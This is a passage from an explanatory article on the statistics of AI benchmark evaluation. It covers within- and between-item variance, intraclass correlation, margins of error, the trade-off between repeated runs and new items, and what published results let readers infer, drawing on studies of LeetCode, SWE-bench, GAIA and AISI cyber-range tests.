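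For generalized accuracy, the evaluator treats the items as random draws from a large population. A different draw might contain easier or harder items, which adds a second term:

variance for new items = between / n + within / (nR)

Only the within-item term shrinks as R grows.

With one run per item, the second formula becomes (between + within)/n. The two parts always add up to μ(1−μ), so the variance is μ(1−μ)/n under the fixed-subset reading, the equal-chance reading and anything in between. One run per item is therefore enough to calculate a correct margin of error for new items. A margin for the benchmark's own items requires the within-item variance alone, which one run per item can't isolate, so the margin for new items serves only as an upper limit for it.

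The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 100 items at a pass rate of 60%. Each is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| How p is distributed | These items, 1 run | These items, 5 runs | New items, 1 run | New items, 5 runs | New items, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Mixture (40 at 1, 40 at 0.5, 20 at 0) | 6.2 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
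| Equal chance | 9.6 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 0 |

People often mistakenly treat five runs on each of 100 items as 500 independent results. That gives a margin of 4.3 points in every row, which is correct only if all items have an equal chance of success. For the mixture, this margin is too wide for the benchmark's own items and too narrow for new ones.

Mustahsan and colleagues print this pooled formula, although they give the correct one later in the same paper. They ran GPT-5 on the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level, 64 times each, and it scored 44.2%. The pooled formula would put a margin of 2.4 points around that score, but with the ICC they report, the margin for new questions is about 15 points.

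### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of these errors on real results. In March 2026 they took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They asked each of 16 models to solve each problem in Python ten times, five with a detailed prompt and five with a minimal one, and submitted every solution to LeetCode's judge. They dropped one problem because five requests to GPT-4.1 got no response, which left 15,840 runs.

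The study's summary figures leave out o4-mini and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because their settings were not consistent. With the detailed prompt, the ICCs of the other 14 models ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. With the minimal prompt, the median was 0.77. On average across all 16 models, 79.7% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

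For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the original 99. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6% with a pooled margin of 4.3 points, but the correct margin was 9.1 points for new problems and 2.1 points for the original 99. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true pass rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

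For new problems, Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling. They drew 99 problems at random from the 99, allowing repeats, then drew five runs from each chosen problem's five, again allowing repeats, and recorded the average. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. In the simulations, intervals made this way contained the true value about 95% of the time.

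The choice of target also affects rankings. When Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the next one down, 12 of the 15 pairs were too close to separate on new problems. Judging by their within-item variances, about half of those 12 pairs do differ on the 99 problems tested. For example, Qwen-Turbo scored 34.7% and Qwen-Max 30.9%, a difference of 3.8 points with a margin of about 1.7 points for these problems. Qwen-Turbo is almost certainly better at them, but Qwen-Max might still do better on a new set. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

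The margin for new problems assumes that the benchmark is a random sample from some population. Zhou and colleagues took every recent problem from one period, and they acknowledge that this assumption is an idealisation.

### What extra runs buy

With unlimited runs, the within-item term disappears and the variance for new items falls to between/n. The margin of error is then √ICC times the margin with one run per item. For the median model on LeetCode, √0.74 is 0.86, so unlimited runs narrow the interval by only 14%. For the other models, the maximum reduction ranges from 2% to 23%. Five runs per item already narrow the median model's interval by 11%, whereas five times as many problems with one run each would narrow it by 55%.

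These limits don't apply to every benchmark. GPT-5.1's ICC on the chemistry simulator questions was about 0.35, so unlimited runs would narrow its interval by about 41%. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and note that a higher temperature would probably increase the within-item variance. Most of their problems were also very easy or very hard for any given model, so repeated runs had little variation to average out.

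There is no such limit for the benchmark's own items, and quadrupling the number of runs always halves the margin. Reducing GPT-4.1's margin on the 99 problems to one point would take about 21 runs per problem.

### When is a second run worth more than a new item?

If a benchmark needs new items, somebody has to write and check them. A budget then pays for n = budget / (item cost + R × run cost) items. Substituting this into the variance for new items gives:

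variance = (between + within/R) × (item cost + R × run cost) / budget

Raising R makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger. The variance is lowest when the two effects balance, which gives Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs:

R* = √[(within × item cost) / (between × run cost)]

GPT-4.1's within-item variance was 0.29 times its between-item variance. If a new problem costs $50 and a run costs $1, the best number of runs per problem is √(0.29 × 50), or about 3.8. The table shows what a budget of $5,400 would buy.

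| Runs per problem | Problems | Margin for new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 100 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 90 | 9.1 points |

The margins are so similar that a rough estimate of the costs is enough. At GPT-4.1's ratio, a second run per problem is worth paying for only if a new problem costs more than about seven runs. The formula assumes that all problems cost the same to write and all runs cost the same, so Zhou and colleagues offer it as an illustration rather than a rule.

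When the items already exist and the only expense is running them, an evaluator can best estimate generalized accuracy by running as many different items as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten items 40 times each. Once every available item is in use, only repeated runs can reduce the error further.

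### Does this contradict the advice to repeat?

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as draws from a larger population. To reduce the standard error, he recommends running each question several times, until the within-question variance divided by the number of runs is small compared with the variance between questions. This advice may seem to conflict with the LeetCode results. He also advises evaluators to report the standard error and the number of questions with each score.

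His example again uses questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an ICC of 0.33. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula, but their median model has an ICC of 0.74, so more runs can reduce its variance by at most about a quarter.

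Miller also warns against pooling runs, and he extends the warning to related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and two questions about the same passage are not fully independent evidence. When he accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled.

Adding items is usually the better way to make the score more precise, but measuring how the variance splits requires repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this is the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem. When they estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of the problems, it differed from the ICC on the other half by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs reduced the difference only to about 0.08.

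Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC estimates were still changing with fewer runs. Some of that change probably comes from their formula not correcting for luck, so a corrected formula may need fewer runs. But measuring pass^10 without assuming a curve takes at least ten runs per task.

In one case, an evaluator can learn the split without repeated runs. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the probability it assigns to the correct token is p. Miller recommends using these probabilities as scores, which removes the within-item variance from the estimate. These probabilities also give the whole distribution of p across questions. The method doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before answering.

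### Comparing two systems

Extra runs are often worth much more when the aim is to compare two systems. Two models usually find many of the same items hard, so much of the variation between items cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item. The chance variation in both models' runs remains:

variance of the difference = [variance of (p_A − p_B) + within_A/R + within_B/R] / n

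Wang estimated these parts for thousands of pairs of models and found that the part due to runs was usually larger than the part due to questions. If two models each score about 50% on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, comparing their overall scores can establish a difference only if it is at least about 11 points. Either averaging over many runs or comparing the models problem by problem lowers this minimum to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

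Averaging over more runs helps most when the two models being compared are closely related. Wang compared two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error due to the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error due to variation between runs, so averaging over 36 runs would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

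An evaluator can work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Take Miller's evenly spread questions and assume that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. With one run on each of 198 questions, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.9 points. With ten runs, she has the same chance of detecting 6.8 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points, because he puts the variance of p_A − p_B at 1/9, while his assumptions imply 1/12.)

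The calculation is simpler on a fixed benchmark. DeepSWE-preview's full-run scores on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a new version's scores varied as much, detecting a 2-point improvement on the same 500 problems with 80% probability would take about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a 3-point improvement would take four. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many published improvements of this size are based on single runs. In their 12 set-ups, an agent's best and worst full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

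### What published results let a reader infer

A reader can calculate the margin of error for new items from a single-run score and the number of items, but can't tell how much of the score comes from items the model solves every time and how much from items it solves only sometimes. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers too rarely state the number of runs, so a reader may not know whether a score comes from one run or several.

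Averaging several runs gives a more precise pass rate, but the average alone still doesn't show how many tasks the model solves every time and how many it solves only sometimes. AISI's 73% for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is an average over five runs. The results of the individual runs could show how many hacking exercises the model solved all five times.

If a report also gives the variation between full runs, readers can estimate the ICC. Wang criticises the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper because they cover only this variation. Such intervals suit a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, but they are too narrow for a claim about terminal work in general, particularly as the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang accepts limiting the claim to the benchmark's own questions when those questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

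*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, has appendix sections on run-to-run variance, sampling settings and the handling of failures. The models' developers also removed 5.3% of the items in 15 benchmark sets after three language-model judges had all flagged them as flawed. Removing items can change both the pass rate and the ICC, so readers need to know which items remain.

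A third kind of result counts successes on one task. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports AISI's April 2026 finding that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The 95% interval for p on that attack is 7% to 65%, and the count doesn't show how p varies across other attacks.

For a safety evaluator, even the lower end of that interval matters. If p is 7%, an attacker with ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A single success is also enough to show that a system can do a task. Wang makes a similar point about important open problems in mathematics, where nobody would object to a sample of one.

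Ten attempts are too few to show a modest improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the newer version in six, but two systems that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI has other evidence of progress, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version's three successes on The Last Ones, but the true chances of those two systems could still be far apart.

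### A results table that shows the split

Researchers at Princeton have asked NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluations, alongside accuracy. A short table is enough to report both. The example uses GPT-5.1's results on the chemistry simulator questions.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and settings | GPT-5.1 with the PHREEQC simulator, plus the prompt, temperature, time and token limits, grader and dates |
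| Items and runs | 200 questions, 4 runs each |
| Pass rate | 50.0% |
| Questions with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 passes | 40, 44, 34, 40, 42 |
| Within-item variance | 0.16 |
| ICC | 0.35 |
| pass^2 and pass^4 | 34% and 21% |
| pass@2 and pass@4 | 66% and 80% |
| 95% margin for these questions | ±2.8 points |
| 95% margin for new questions | ±5.0 points |

The most useful line is the one that shows how many questions the model passed on no runs, one run, two runs, and so on, because a reader can use it to calculate the pass rate and every figure below it. With 20 runs per question, a report could group these counts, but it should keep the questions the model always passed and those it never passed separate from the rest.

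A report should also list the score of each full run. If these scores vary more than the within-item variance predicts, as GPT-5.1's did, something may have affected whole runs, which would make the 2.8-point margin too narrow. A report on refusals can use the same table, with answered requests in place of passes, but it needs another line showing how often the judge changes its verdict on the same response.

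Readers can't use the counts to compare two systems item by item, because the counts don't show which items each system passed. To allow that comparison, evaluators have to publish the result of every run on every item. Wang recommends that leaderboards do this, with several runs per question, so that other researchers can calculate the margins for any pair of models.
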